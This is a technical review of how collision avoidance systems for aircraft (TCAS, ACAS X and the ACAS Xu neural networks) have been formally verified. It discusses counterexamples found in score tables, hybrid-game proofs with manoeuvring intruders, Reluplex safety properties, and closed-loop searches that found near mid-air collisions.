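- 45 height differences, and 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft
- 33 records of the previous advisory and of whether the pilot seems to be following it

The product of these numbers is 648,591,384,375. Each check was short because the safe region already accounts for the whole future of the encounter, but the checks for the journal version still took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

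At each point, the program looked up the table's advisory and tested it against the safe region. It recorded a counterexample only if the advisory failed and some other advisory passed. Jeannin and colleagues ran the comparison once for pilots who respond immediately and once for pilots who respond after three seconds:

| | Three-second delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, or beyond help | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |
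| A safer advisory was available | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7% figure includes unresolvable states, in which no possible advisory would have passed, so it is not the share of the table that is safe. The journal version counts these states separately from those that passed, but only for the roughly 196 billion states in which no advisory is yet in force. With a three-second delay and a pilot who may accelerate at up to g/3 in the wrong direction before responding, there were 14.95 billion counterexamples and 11.59 billion unresolvable states. About 169 billion states, or 86%, passed.

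Counterexamples make up 7.6% of that smaller total. The two papers report almost the same number of counterexamples, so they probably found them in the same states and divided by different totals.

Slower pilots produce fewer counterexamples, partly because of how a counterexample is defined. A delay can make the alternative advisory fail too, which turns a counterexample into an unresolvable state. A lower count of counterexamples is therefore not evidence of a safer system. In the journal version, increasing the delay from zero to three seconds removed about 0.5 billion counterexamples and added about 1.2 billion unresolvable states.

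### "Do not climb"

The most important counterexample begins with two aircraft 4,000 ft apart and closing head-on at 180 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 ft above the ownship and descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the ownship is climbing at the same rate.

If both aircraft continue as they are, they do not collide. They pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 ft apart, and at 22 seconds the ownship passes about 1,000 ft above the intruder.

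The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once with a vertical acceleration of g/4 levels off after six seconds, about 155 ft above the starting altitude. The intruder keeps descending and is only 89 ft above that altitude when the aircraft meet. The advisory therefore causes an NMAC, with the aircraft passing about 66 ft apart vertically.

Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table and found that a major cause was inaccurate estimation of horizontal timing. The system is sensitive to such errors because the vertical logic's only horizontal information is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. ACAS X gets its scores from two tables in succession. The first has 698,819 points, one for each combination of distance, relative speed and angle, and supplies the timing. The second uses that timing to score the vertical advisories, so if the timing is wrong, its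 advice suits a different encounter.

Suppose the system had predicted that the aircraft would meet after 12 seconds instead of 22. An ownship that kept climbing would then be at exactly the intruder's height when they met, while one that levelled off would pass about 445 ft below. "Do not climb" would be the right advisory for that encounter.

The development team responded by starting work on the timing estimates. All the published counts come from tables made before the change, so they do not show how much it helped.

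Run 12 had produced a very similar case, with a closing speed of 200 ft/s and a height difference of 600 ft. In the journal version, Jeannin and colleagues report that the ACAS X team had independently found that behaviour in simulation and was already addressing it in a later revision. The episode shows that comparing a table with a proof can find real design errors, but not that simulation would have missed this one. The comparison also gave the designers a list of every grid point where the table's advice failed the test, which simulation could not provide. They also received test encounters, built from the counterexamples, for stress tests of the full system.

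### Is 2.3% a lot?

The percentage counts every grid point once, whether aircraft pass through that situation daily or never, so it is not the probability of receiving bad advice. The designers also spaced the points more closely where precision matters. Of the 101 distances, 21 are 1,000 ft or less and only two are above 40,000 ft. One of the four counterexamples that Jeannin and colleagues describe in detail is an extreme case, in which an ownship climbs at 10,000 ft/min towards an intruder that is closing at 2,350 ft/s, about 1,390 knots. To turn the count into a risk, somebody would have to use an encounter model to weight each point by how often real traffic reaches it.

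The bigger problem is that the theorem requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, although it allows the system to change its advice. Early in an encounter, ACAS X often issues no advisory, or a mild one such as "do not climb", and then gives a stronger one later if the danger grows. When Jeannin and colleagues showed their first results to the designers, the designers regarded many of the counterexamples as false alarms.

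In another of the four detailed cases, the intruder is 1,000 ft above the ownship and 150 ft away horizontally, descending at 3,000 ft/min and closing at only 20 ft/s. The table gives no advisory. In the worst case, the pilot begins a climb during the next second, then receives "descend at 1,500 ft/min" and obeys immediately. The intruder is descending twice as fast and slowly catches up. About 32 seconds after the start, it reaches the back edge of the NMAC zone, 99.84 ft vertically and 484 ft horizontally from the ownship.

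If the system had ordered the descent one second earlier, there would have been no NMAC, so the case counts as a counterexample. But the NMAC happens only if nobody does anything more for half a minute, and ACAS X recalculates its advice every second. If ACAS X strengthened the descent to 2,500 ft/min after ten seconds, and the pilot took three seconds to respond, the aircraft would stay nearly 400 ft apart vertically until they were clear of each other.

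Jeannin and colleagues replayed many of the counterexamples in the full system, and later advisories resolved many of them. They then extended the theorem so that an advisory passes if a later one can still make the encounter safe. For the same three-second delay, the number of counterexamples fell by 98%, from 14.95 billion to about 278 million. This is the best available evidence that most of the 2.3% is due to the strict standard rather than bad advice. The remaining cases deserve more attention because, once the table has issued its first advisory, later ones may be unable to make the encounter safe.

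The test can also be too strict in smaller ways. For instance, a climb advisory fails the test when the intruder is well above and the two aircraft are exactly 500 ft apart horizontally and moving away from each other, even though the ownship would need infinite acceleration to cause an NMAC.

Other counterexamples count as NMACs in the model, but only by a small margin. In one of the four detailed cases, the intruder drifts past the ownship at 10 ft/s with a horizontal miss distance of 498 ft. The table's advisory is again "do not climb", and the worst-case pilot accelerates upwards for three seconds before obeying. The aircraft end up about 82 ft apart vertically, whereas the ownship's original climb would have taken it nearly 900 ft above the intruder. The advisory does look unhelpful, but with 3 ft more horizontal distance, the same flight would not have counted as an NMAC.

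Straight flight is also not always the most likely outcome. The journal version points out that an aircraft climbing or descending fast may well be about to level off. Advice that fails for the straight path may still be the best on average.

### What the comparison could have missed

These reasons suggest that 2.3% overstates the problem. But an analysis that assumes straight flight and perfect sensing can also miss unsafe advice. The research group's web page, *Case Study*, describes the restrictions on the intruder in these analyses as severe.

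Jeannin and colleagues left out the online adjustments partly because including them would have made an already huge calculation several orders of magnitude larger, so the comparison did not cover encounters with several intruders or coordination with an intruder that has its own collision avoidance system. They also left out the level-off advisory for multiple threats, which the designers had only recently added.

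The comparison also skipped the space between grid points, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They verified the safe regions. They also suggested building those regions into ACAS X, for example as an extra online adjustment that penalises any advisory outside its safe region.

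## What if pilots, intruders or timing depart from the model?

A safety theorem can allow for a slower pilot or an intruder that changes course, but the system must then alert earlier or the pilot must manoeuvre harder. In the theorems with a manoeuvring intruder, the guarantee is also weaker.

### Five seconds of delay

In the previous section's level-flight example, two aircraft at the same height close at 800 ft/s and the ownship receives "climb at 1,500 ft/min". If the pilot responds at once, the advisory is safe when issued at least about 4,940 ft from the intruder. The ACAS X design allows the pilot five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds to respond to a strengthened one. A pilot who flies level for five seconds before climbing needs another 4,000 ft, or about 8,940 ft in all.

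Jeannin and colleagues' model allows worse than level flight during the delay. The pilot can accelerate in the wrong direction, since the advisory may arrive just as the pilot is starting a descent. If the pilot pushes down at g/3, or 10.7 ft/s², then after five seconds the ownship is 134 ft lower and descending at about 3,200 ft/min. The pilot then pulls up at g/4 and reaches the required climb rate 9.8 seconds later, by which time the ownship is 274 ft below its starting altitude. Climbing at 25 ft/s, it takes another 15 seconds to get 100 ft above the intruder.

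| Pilot's first five seconds | Time to get 100 ft above the intruder | Starting distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 5.6 s | 4,940 ft |
| Flies level | 10.6 s | 8,940 ft |
| Pushes down at g/3 | 29.7 s | 24,290 ft |
| Pushes down at g/2 | 44.7 s | 36,250 ft |

A pilot who does nothing for five seconds delays the climb by five seconds, but one who pushes down at g/3 for that long delays it by 24 seconds, because the pilot must then stop the descent and regain the lost height at a modest climb rate.

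The answer depends heavily on how badly the pilot might behave, and nobody knows that limit precisely. Jeannin and colleagues give g/2 as the usual bound on vertical acceleration, but concede that it may be unrealistic to expect a pilot to accelerate that hard during the delay. At 15,000 ft, TCAS II gives its advisory about 30 seconds before closest approach. Guaranteeing a climb under the g/2 assumption would mean alerting pilots about 15 seconds earlier, which many of them would presumably find annoying.

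From anywhere inside these large distances, some permitted response leads to an NMAC, but it is not always the most extreme one. From 16,000 ft, a pilot who pushes down at g/3 is still about 140 ft below the intruder when the aircraft meet, which is enough to avoid an NMAC. A pilot who pushes down at g/4 has by then climbed back to within about 10 ft of the intruder's height. The test for a climb advisory therefore has to cover every permitted response, including those between the prompt climb and the extreme dive.

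### Relying on a later advisory

A system that continuously monitors the g/4 encounter would intervene before the aircraft pass each other. After five seconds the ownship is 100 ft lower and descending at 2,400 ft/min. Suppose the system now reverses its advice to "descend at 1,500 ft/min", and the pilot keeps pulling up for another five seconds before obeying. The ownship then passes about 410 ft below the intruder.

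Jeannin and colleagues call an advisory *safeable* if it passes their extended test, which allows for such corrections. To test a climb advisory, they work out the lowest and highest paths that the ownship could follow until the next advisory takes effect. The advisory passes if either of these holds:

- The lowest path stays above the intruder's danger zone for now, and the strongest available climb from the end of that path is safe for ever.
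- The highest path stays below it for now, and the strongest available descent from the end of that path is safe for ever.

The second condition needs limits on the pilot's upward acceleration and climb speed, typically g/2 and 10,000 ft/min. The earlier model did not have them. Without these limits, the ownship could be at any height when the order to descend arrives.

A counterexample is now more serious because, once the system has given this advisory, no single follow-up is guaranteed to make the encounter safe, although a different first advisory would have left a safe follow-up available.

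In one such case, the aircraft are 1,500 ft apart and closing at only 90 ft/s. The intruder is 300 ft above the ownship and descending at 3,000 ft/min, while the ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. The pilot starts to follow the first advisory after five seconds and could follow a second one after seven. But ACAS X can order a descent of at most 2,500 ft/min, so the vertical gap keeps shrinking. Because the closing speed is so low, the aircraft spend seven seconds within 500 ft of each other horizontally, long enough for the intruder to catch up. "Climb at 1,500 ft/min" would have worked as the first advisory, because a stronger climb could then have taken the ownship above the intruder before the aircraft came that close.

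The safeable test is also much more sensitive to the pilot model than the original test. With the same delays of five and seven seconds, Jeannin and colleagues varied how hard the pilot might accelerate during the delay, from almost nothing to g/2. Between the two ends of this range, the number of counterexamples differed by 4% under the original test (14.8 billion and 15.3 billion) and 28-fold under the safeable test (32 million and 899 million). Part of the 28-fold increase comes from pilots who exceed the advisory, because the researchers widened that allowance at the same time. Most of the original test's counterexamples hardly depended on the pilot, because they came from mild early advice that the system could correct later. How many of the remaining counterexamples are real problems depends largely on how one assumes pilots will behave.

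The safeable test is still stricter than it needs to be. It requires one follow-up, fixed in advance, that works for every path the ownship might have taken, whereas ACAS X chooses its next advisory after the ownship's actual path is known. The analysis is too lenient in other respects. The published theorem for safeable advisories assumes the pilot complies at once, and delays are included only in the comparison with the table. Jeannin and colleagues also expected, but did not formally prove, that the system could always find another safeable advisory when needed.

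### Letting the intruder manoeuvre

In all of this the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, drop that assumption by changing the kind of model. A proof about an ordinary hybrid system covers every choice that the model leaves open, without regard to who makes it. A *hybrid game* divides the choices between two players:

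1. The opponent picks any advisory that passes the safety test. This way the proof covers all such advisories, including the least helpful.
2. The ownship's pilot picks a vertical acceleration, without knowing what the intruder will do.
3. The intruder picks its own acceleration, and may change it as often as it likes while the aircraft fly on.

The theorem guarantees that the ownship has a *winning strategy*, a way of choosing its acceleration that prevents an NMAC whatever the intruder does within its limits. This matters even when the intruder isn't hostile, because two pilots trying to avoid a collision can still choose conflicting manoeuvres.

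The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the theorems of Jeannin and colleagues guaranteed safety for every pilot who complied with the advisory, while the game guarantees only that at least one response is safe, which the pilot has to find.

In the level-flight example, the intruder starts 4,940 ft away and begins to climb at g/8 just as the ownship receives the advisory "climb at 1,500 ft/min". The pilot complies by pulling up at g/4 until the ownship reaches 1,500 ft/min, then holding that rate. The aircraft still pass about 40 ft apart because the intruder has also been climbing.

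In the winning strategy, the pilot adds the intruder's maximum acceleration, here g/8, to the usual minimum of g/4. The pilot accelerates at this combined rate until the ownship is climbing 1,500 ft/min faster than the intruder, then keeps accelerating at g/8 in case the intruder does the same. When the intruder comes within 500 ft horizontally, the ownship is 100 ft above it and climbing at about 2,840 ft/min, faster than the highest climb rate ACAS X can command.

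If the intruder can accelerate, the safe region can stay the same size only if the ownship manoeuvres harder. If the pilot can manage no more than g/4 in total, half of that is needed to cancel the intruder's acceleration, and the required starting distance grows from 4,940 to about 6,190 ft. The theorem does not guarantee safety against an intruder that can accelerate as hard as the ownship. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that no strategy could guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

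A separate theorem covers an intruder that can change the horizontal closing speed. The speed can change at any moment to any value between zero and a fixed maximum, but the intruder cannot turn around and chase the ownship. When the intruder flies straight, an advisory may be safe because the intruder will have passed before the ownship descends to its height. An intruder that can slow down may still be there, so the ownship has to get above it and stay above it.

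The most general model combines later advisories with an intruder that manoeuvres vertically.

| Theorem | Pilot | Each advisory must be safe | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | any compliant response after a delay | for ever | flies straight |
| Safeable advisories | any compliant response, no delay | until a later one takes over | flies straight |
| Vertical game | one winning response, no delay | for ever | accelerates vertically |
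| Horizontal game | one winning response, no delay | for ever | changes closing speed |
| Vertical game with later advisories | one winning response, no delay | until a later one takes over | accelerates vertically |

The last theorem's strategy depends on the pilot reacting at the instant when the relative climb rate crosses a limit, but ACAS X updates about once a second. In that second, an intruder accelerating at g/8 can change the relative climb rate by about 240 ft/min. This error is small, but the theorem does not cover it. The safety condition also requires only that some later target rate would work, even if ACAS X cannot order that rate.

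The proofs grew quickly as the models became more general. The proof for one advisory and a straight-flying intruder took 163 steps, and KeYmaera X checked it in 18 seconds. Adding later advisories and vertical manoeuvres raised this to 2,782 steps and 23 minutes. Cleaveland and colleagues report no new comparison with the score table, so nobody has published how much ACAS X advice would pass the game version of the test.

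### Roundabouts, TCAS and parallel runways

Earlier proofs about aircraft had the same problem. In a roundabout manoeuvre, two aircraft on conflicting paths agree on a circle, fly round it in the same direction and leave when they are clear. Checks on simplified models had suggested that the classical version works when the aircraft approach at right angles. Platzer and Clarke reported in *Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (2009) that their software had since found collisions for other approach directions. Another version avoids these collisions by having the aircraft join the circle along a tangent, and they proved that it keeps up to five aircraft apart. But it requires each aircraft to change heading instantly as it joins, which no aircraft can do.

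Platzer and Clarke replaced the instant turn with a curve. Each aircraft first turns right through 60 degrees and then left around the circle. The proof for the circling phase carried over unchanged, but the entry now takes time, during which the aircraft could come too close. The manoeuvre therefore has to start earlier. To keep the aircraft a distance p apart on a circle of radius r, the initial separation must be at least

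√2 (p + 2πr/3)

Platzer and Clarke quote five miles as the required horizontal separation. An airliner banking at 30 degrees at 450 knots flies a circle with a radius of about five miles. With these values, the aircraft must be about 22 miles apart before they begin the maneuver. Some of that distance is slack, because the proof allows for any curved path during the entry, not just the prescribed one. The theorem still assumes that the aircraft fly at equal speeds and change phase simultaneously, and it leaves out disturbances such as wind.

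The proof for TCAS depended most on an assumption about coordination. In 1997, Lygeros and Lynch, in *On the Formal Verification of the TCAS Conflict Resolution Algorithms*, modelled two equipped aircraft with their sensors, pilots, threat logic and the radio channel between them, including bounded sensor errors and message delays. They showed that once the predicted vertical separation at closest approach, minus an allowance for error in the measured climb rates, reaches the required threshold, it stays at or above it.

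The proof assumes that both pilots comply, that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and that the two systems eventually settle on fixed, opposite advisories. Jeannin and colleagues single out this last assumption because the coordination logic is supposed to produce opposite advisories. The version of TCAS then in use never changed the direction of an advisory during an encounter. A newer version, in testing at the time, could reverse an advisory if a pilot ignored it, and Lygeros and Lynch warned that this might lead to unnecessary reversals or to systems that never settle. The separation result covers the easier part of the encounter, after coordination has succeeded, and doesn't apply if the advisories keep changing.

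Livadas, Lygeros and Lynch (2000) developed this approach further in *High-level modeling and analysis of the traffic alert and collision avoidance system*. They argue that a model needs to include the aircraft, sensors and pilots as well as the software.

NASA faced a similar problem in its Airborne Information for Lateral Spacing (AILS) project, which aimed to allow approaches to closely spaced parallel runways when pilots cannot see each other. According to Muñoz (2000), the alerting algorithm uses the current states of the two aircraft to predict possible collisions and triggers a series of alerts. Extensive simulation had found no major flaw, but Butler (2001) pointed out that simulation could not settle whether some path leads to a conflict without an alarm, or how much warning an alarm guarantees. NASA's stated goal for its formal work was to show that the algorithm meets its requirements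 in all possible parallel landings.

A proof about all possible flight paths has to limit how sharply an aircraft can turn, because no alarm would come early enough if turns could be arbitrarily sharp. The researchers therefore described the flight paths with continuous equations in which the ground speed is constant and the bank angle never exceeds 35 degrees. At 210 ft/s, the lowest speed in the model, an aircraft at that bank turns by about six degrees a second and needs about 17 seconds to cross the 2,500 ft between the closest runways. A steeper bank would leave less time, and the proof would not cover it.

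### The case for explicit assumptions

Real pilots and aircraft may not behave as these proofs assume. The researchers' best defense is that they have to write down the assumptions in a formal model, so other people can check them and relax them one at a time. For example, anyone can compare the pilot response times measured in flight tests with the five seconds in the theorem. The ACAS X formulas contain symbols instead of fixed numbers, so researchers can account for a slower pilot or a weaker climb by changing the values, without a new proof. Simulations also rely on assumptions about pilots and intruders, but those assumptions are part of a statistical model, which makes it harder to tell which of them a good result depends on.

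Proofs can also be built so that one part is replaceable. Platzer and Clarke's theorem covers any entry to the roundabout that keeps the aircraft apart and brings them onto the circle within a known time. *Case Study* describes later work that removed other restrictions, with controllers proved safe for any number of aircraft, even when a newcomer does not know that a manoeuvre is under way.

Listing a theorem's assumptions can also show that it does not yet fit the system it is meant for. In *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs*, Adler and Jeannin derived safe regions for horizontal turns and listed six simplifying assumptions, including that the intruder does not move, the turn starts immediately, and the ownship turns through a fixed angle before flying straight. ACAS Xu gives a turn rate, such as 1.5 degrees per second, but no angle at which to stop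 turning, so the region does not match the advice. Adler and Jeannin acknowledge this and propose a safeable version, in which the ownship roughly continues on its earlier path until the pilot or autopilot acts on the advisory, and then turns as hard as it can in either direction.

This defence is sound but limited, because relaxing assumptions one at a time does not produce a theorem that relaxes them together. In the head-on encounter at 15,000 ft that ended in an NMAC, the pilot took five seconds to respond and the intruder began descending immediately. Neither theorem applies to this encounter, because the delayed-response theorem allows only for the slow pilot and the game theorem allows only for the descending intruder.

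## Can a neural network pass its checks and still cause a collision?

A neural network can pass its checks and still cause a collision, and the ACAS Xu prototype networks are the clearest example. Most proofs about these networks cover only a single piece of advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) followed the advice through whole encounters and, within a minute of computing, found some that end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). In one, the aircraft would have passed thousands of feet apart if the network had given no advice.

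### From a table to 45 networks

The prototype networks compress the horizontal ACAS Xu table, which takes more than 2 GB. Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that all 45 networks together take less than 3 MB.

Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Its five inputs describe the rest of the encounter:

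- the distance to the intruder
- the intruder's bearing, measured from the ownship's nose
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the speed of each aircraft

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the option with the lowest score, the reverse of the score table described earlier. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons between its inputs and outputs, so it consists of about 13,300 numbers.

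A network trained to imitate a table does not always pick the same advisory as the table. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained networks for the simplified systems VCAS and HCAS, with a heavier penalty for errors that could change which advisory scores best. The VCAS networks still disagreed with their table about 5% of the time and the HCAS networks about 2%. Some later designs store corrections alongside the network, but most verification research has studied the 45 prototype networks unmodified.

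### How Reluplex searches for a violation

The neurons in these networks are ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off), so it is linear in each state. If every neuron's state were fixed, the network would be linear too, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could check a property directly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

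Reluplex avoids trying every combination of "on" and "off" neurons. It treats the input and output of each neuron as separate variables and temporarily allows mismatches between them. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs the neurons whose outputs don't match their inputs. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times.

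The paper illustrates the procedure with a toy network in which two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The task is to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. The first neuron must then output 0.5, so Reluplex sets that neuron's input to 0.5 as well, which makes x = 0.5. Reluplex has therefore found such an input without splitting any neuron into cases.

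On the real networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

To prove a property, Reluplex shows in the same way that no counterexample exists.

### The ten properties

*Reluplex* defines ten properties, some for nearly all of the networks and some for only one:

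| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | Same | "clear of conflict" is not the worst | 36 | proved for 1, fails for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching | not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower | not "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved |
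| 5 | Intruder very near, approaching from the left | "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | fails |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "strong left" | 1 | proved |
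| 10 | Intruder far away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

Property 3 shows how exact these statements are. It applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and on a heading within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite to the ownship's. It also requires the ownship to be flying at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. For every such input, the score of "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks in just under eight hours. Property 6, which covers a much larger range of inputs, took 50 hours for one network.

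The failure of property 8 revealed a real error in the network, which did not match the table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

Later work has continued to use these properties and networks. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), Marzari, Corsi and colleagues used them to test a method for estimating the share of inputs that violate a property. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and still cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign that the technique could work on real networks. The annual verification competition also includes problems of this form.

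### Thirty-six networks with a violation

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) counts 36 of the 45 networks as violating at least one property that applies to them. It attributes the count to the 2017 results, which contain 35 failures of property 2 and one of property 8, all in networks for which the previous advisory was a turn. It counts the other nine networks as safe, although Reluplex never determined whether property 7 holds for one of them. Marzari and colleagues later found 34 failures of property 2 instead of 35.

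The number is less alarming than it sounds because nearly all of it comes from property 2. That property applies when the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and flying at 36 knots or less, while the ownship flies at 678 knots or more. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they sometimes violate the property by giving "clear of conflict" the worst score of the five advisories. The researchers later judged this acceptable. For one of the failing networks, Marzari and colleagues estimated that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs in the property's range violate it.

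### Why satisfying all ten would not be enough

Six of the ten properties (1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10) limit unnecessary advice when the intruder is far away or well separated in altitude. A network could satisfy all six without ever preventing a collision.

The other four properties concern close intruders, and two apply too late to help. In property 3, the aircraft close at about 1,940 ft/s or more, so they go from 1,800 ft apart to within 500 ft in less than 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 ft before they meet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, every situation that property 3 covers ends in an NMAC, whatever the network advises. Property 5 applies to an intruder at the same altitude between 250 and 400 ft away, when the NMAC has already begun.

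Even where there is time to act, property 3 rules out only one of the five answers, so a turn towards the intruder would satisfy it. None of the ten properties covers what happens after the network gives its advice. During an encounter, the system runs a network about once a second, and each answer helps determine which network it runs next and on what inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer call the properties "only sanity checks". The Reluplex team suggested combining their solver with the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues to check whether following the advice avoids collisions.

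Leino and colleagues added a final layer to the networks that reorders the scores whenever they would violate a property. Nine of the ten properties then hold by construction; the exception is property 1, which concerns the size of a score rather than the order. When they tested each corrected network on 5,000 random inputs, the best-scoring advisory never changed. The corrected networks pass nearly all the checks, but they give almost exactly the same advice as the originals, so there is little reason to expect them to avoid the collisions that the originals cause.

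### Checking the advice against safe regions

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) took up the suggestion to use safe regions. They searched VCAS networks for cases where the network gave an advisory that was not safeable, meaning that no later advisory could correct it, even though a safeable one was available.

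Reluplex accepts only straight-line boundaries, but the safe regions have curved ones. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced each curve with short line segments, placed so that the unsafe area could only grow. They also divided the ownship's climb rate into 100 narrow ranges and assumed the worst rate in each. VCAS has no input for closing speed, only the time until horizontal separation is lost, so they had to assume that the intruder might stay within 500 ft horizontally indefinitely.

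This produced 42,032 questions, which Reluplex took 11 hours to process. It found counterexamples in 3,957 of them (9.4%). About two-thirds of the counterexamples were cases of "clear of conflict", some with a collision only seconds away.

The number of counterexamples doesn't measure how often the network gives bad advice, because each question covers a range of situations and Reluplex stops at the first violation. Many counterexamples also come from a requirement that no network could meet. In some places, the area where a climb is unsafe touches the area where a descent is unsafe at a single point, and the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point to pass. Networks are approximations, so the switch is always slightly off. Using finer line segments didn't change the number of counterexamples. Julian and colleagues proposed a looser test that would ignore situations where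 only one advisory is safeable.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran asked whether an encounter that starts outside the system's range of 60,760 ft could end in an NMAC with the 45 prototype networks running in closed loop.

The analysis assumes conditions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s, the ranges covered in the networks' training. A real system would have to cope with worse conditions, so a failure under these is hard to excuse.

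Their method rounds positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees before passing them to the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each of them. The method works for a network of any size or design because it doesn't require analyzing the neurons.

The search then runs backwards in time:

1. Divide all the possible NMAC situations into small pieces. With the rounding above, there are 1,267,200 of them.
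2. For each piece, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn that the ownship was making.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier situations. Keep only the ones in which a network would have ordered that turn.
4. Repeat from the situations that remain.

If the search runs out of predecessors for a piece, the rounded system cannot reach that piece. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, it has found a complete encounter that starts out of range and ends in an NMAC. Searching backward from the collision saves work because the search never has to follow the encounters that end safely, which are far more numerous.

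The search usually found such an encounter in less than a minute. That alone would only have shown that the rounded system was unsafe. So Bak and Tran took the starting positions and replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and these encounters also ended in NMACs. They describe four cases in detail:

| Case | Ownship | Intruder | Distance at the NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn ordered as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) | 309 ft |
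| Tail chase | 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship, changing altitude difference | 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) | 498.5 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) | 471 ft |

In the first case, Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, since the system orders a weak right turn almost immediately and still fails. Another possible remedy is a strong right turn. Based on the speeds and angles they publish, one started at the same moment and held would have let the intruder pass about 4,000 ft away.

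The third case only just counts. With 2 ft more between the aircraft, it would not have been an NMAC.

### The tail chase

In the second and most troubling case, the intruder is nearly 10 nautical miles behind the ownship and almost ten times as fast. The ownship has already crossed the intruder's path and is moving away from it. If the ownship flew straight on, the intruder would pass about 4,250 ft away.

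For the first seven seconds, the network advises "clear of conflict". Then, with the intruder still 54,500 ft away, it advises a weak right turn, back towards the intruder's path. It keeps advising right turns for almost all of the next minute, and the ownship turns through nearly 90 degrees. The intruder then passes within 254 ft.

Bak and Tran cite this induced NMAC as an example of what a good risk ratio can conceal.

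### A jump from −180 to 180 degrees

The likely cause of the fourth case is a jump in the networks' bearing input. For 86 seconds, the system orders a weak left turn while the intruder's bearing moves round towards the ownship's tail. The networks measure bearing from −180 to 180 degrees, and the two ends meet directly behind the aircraft. When the intruder crosses that line, its true direction changes by little more than a degree, but the input jumps from −179.3 to +179.4. At that moment, with the intruder 4,850 ft away, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right". Sixteen seconds later, the aircraft are 471 ft apart.

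Bearings of −179.3° and 179.4° are nearly the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a range. Nothing in its structure makes it treat them as neighbours, so its scores on either side of the ±180° line agree only as well as training made them agree. Bak and Tran call this jump in the bearing a strong candidate for the root cause, but they did not test this by retraining the network with a different input. The geometry supports their explanation, because the aircraft would have passed about 700 ft apart if the ownship had continued its weak left turn. The jump isn't always harmful. In the tail chase, the bearing crosses the same line and the advice stays the same.

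Designers could avoid this jump by describing the intruder's position with two coordinates, ahead and to the side, instead of a distance and a bearing. Julian and Kochenderfer did so in their HCAS networks, although their reason was that it made their calculations more precise.

### What 300 million simulations found

Developers had evaluated an earlier version of the compressed system with 1.5 million simulated encounters. To test whether simulation on that scale would have found the same failures, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two settings. They drew random starting situations from the whole operating range and made the same favourable assumptions as in their proof attempt.

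When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 NMACs on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. When their altitude difference changed, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters, so most batches would have contained none. NMACs are rarer in that setting because the aircraft must also reach the same altitude at the right moment.

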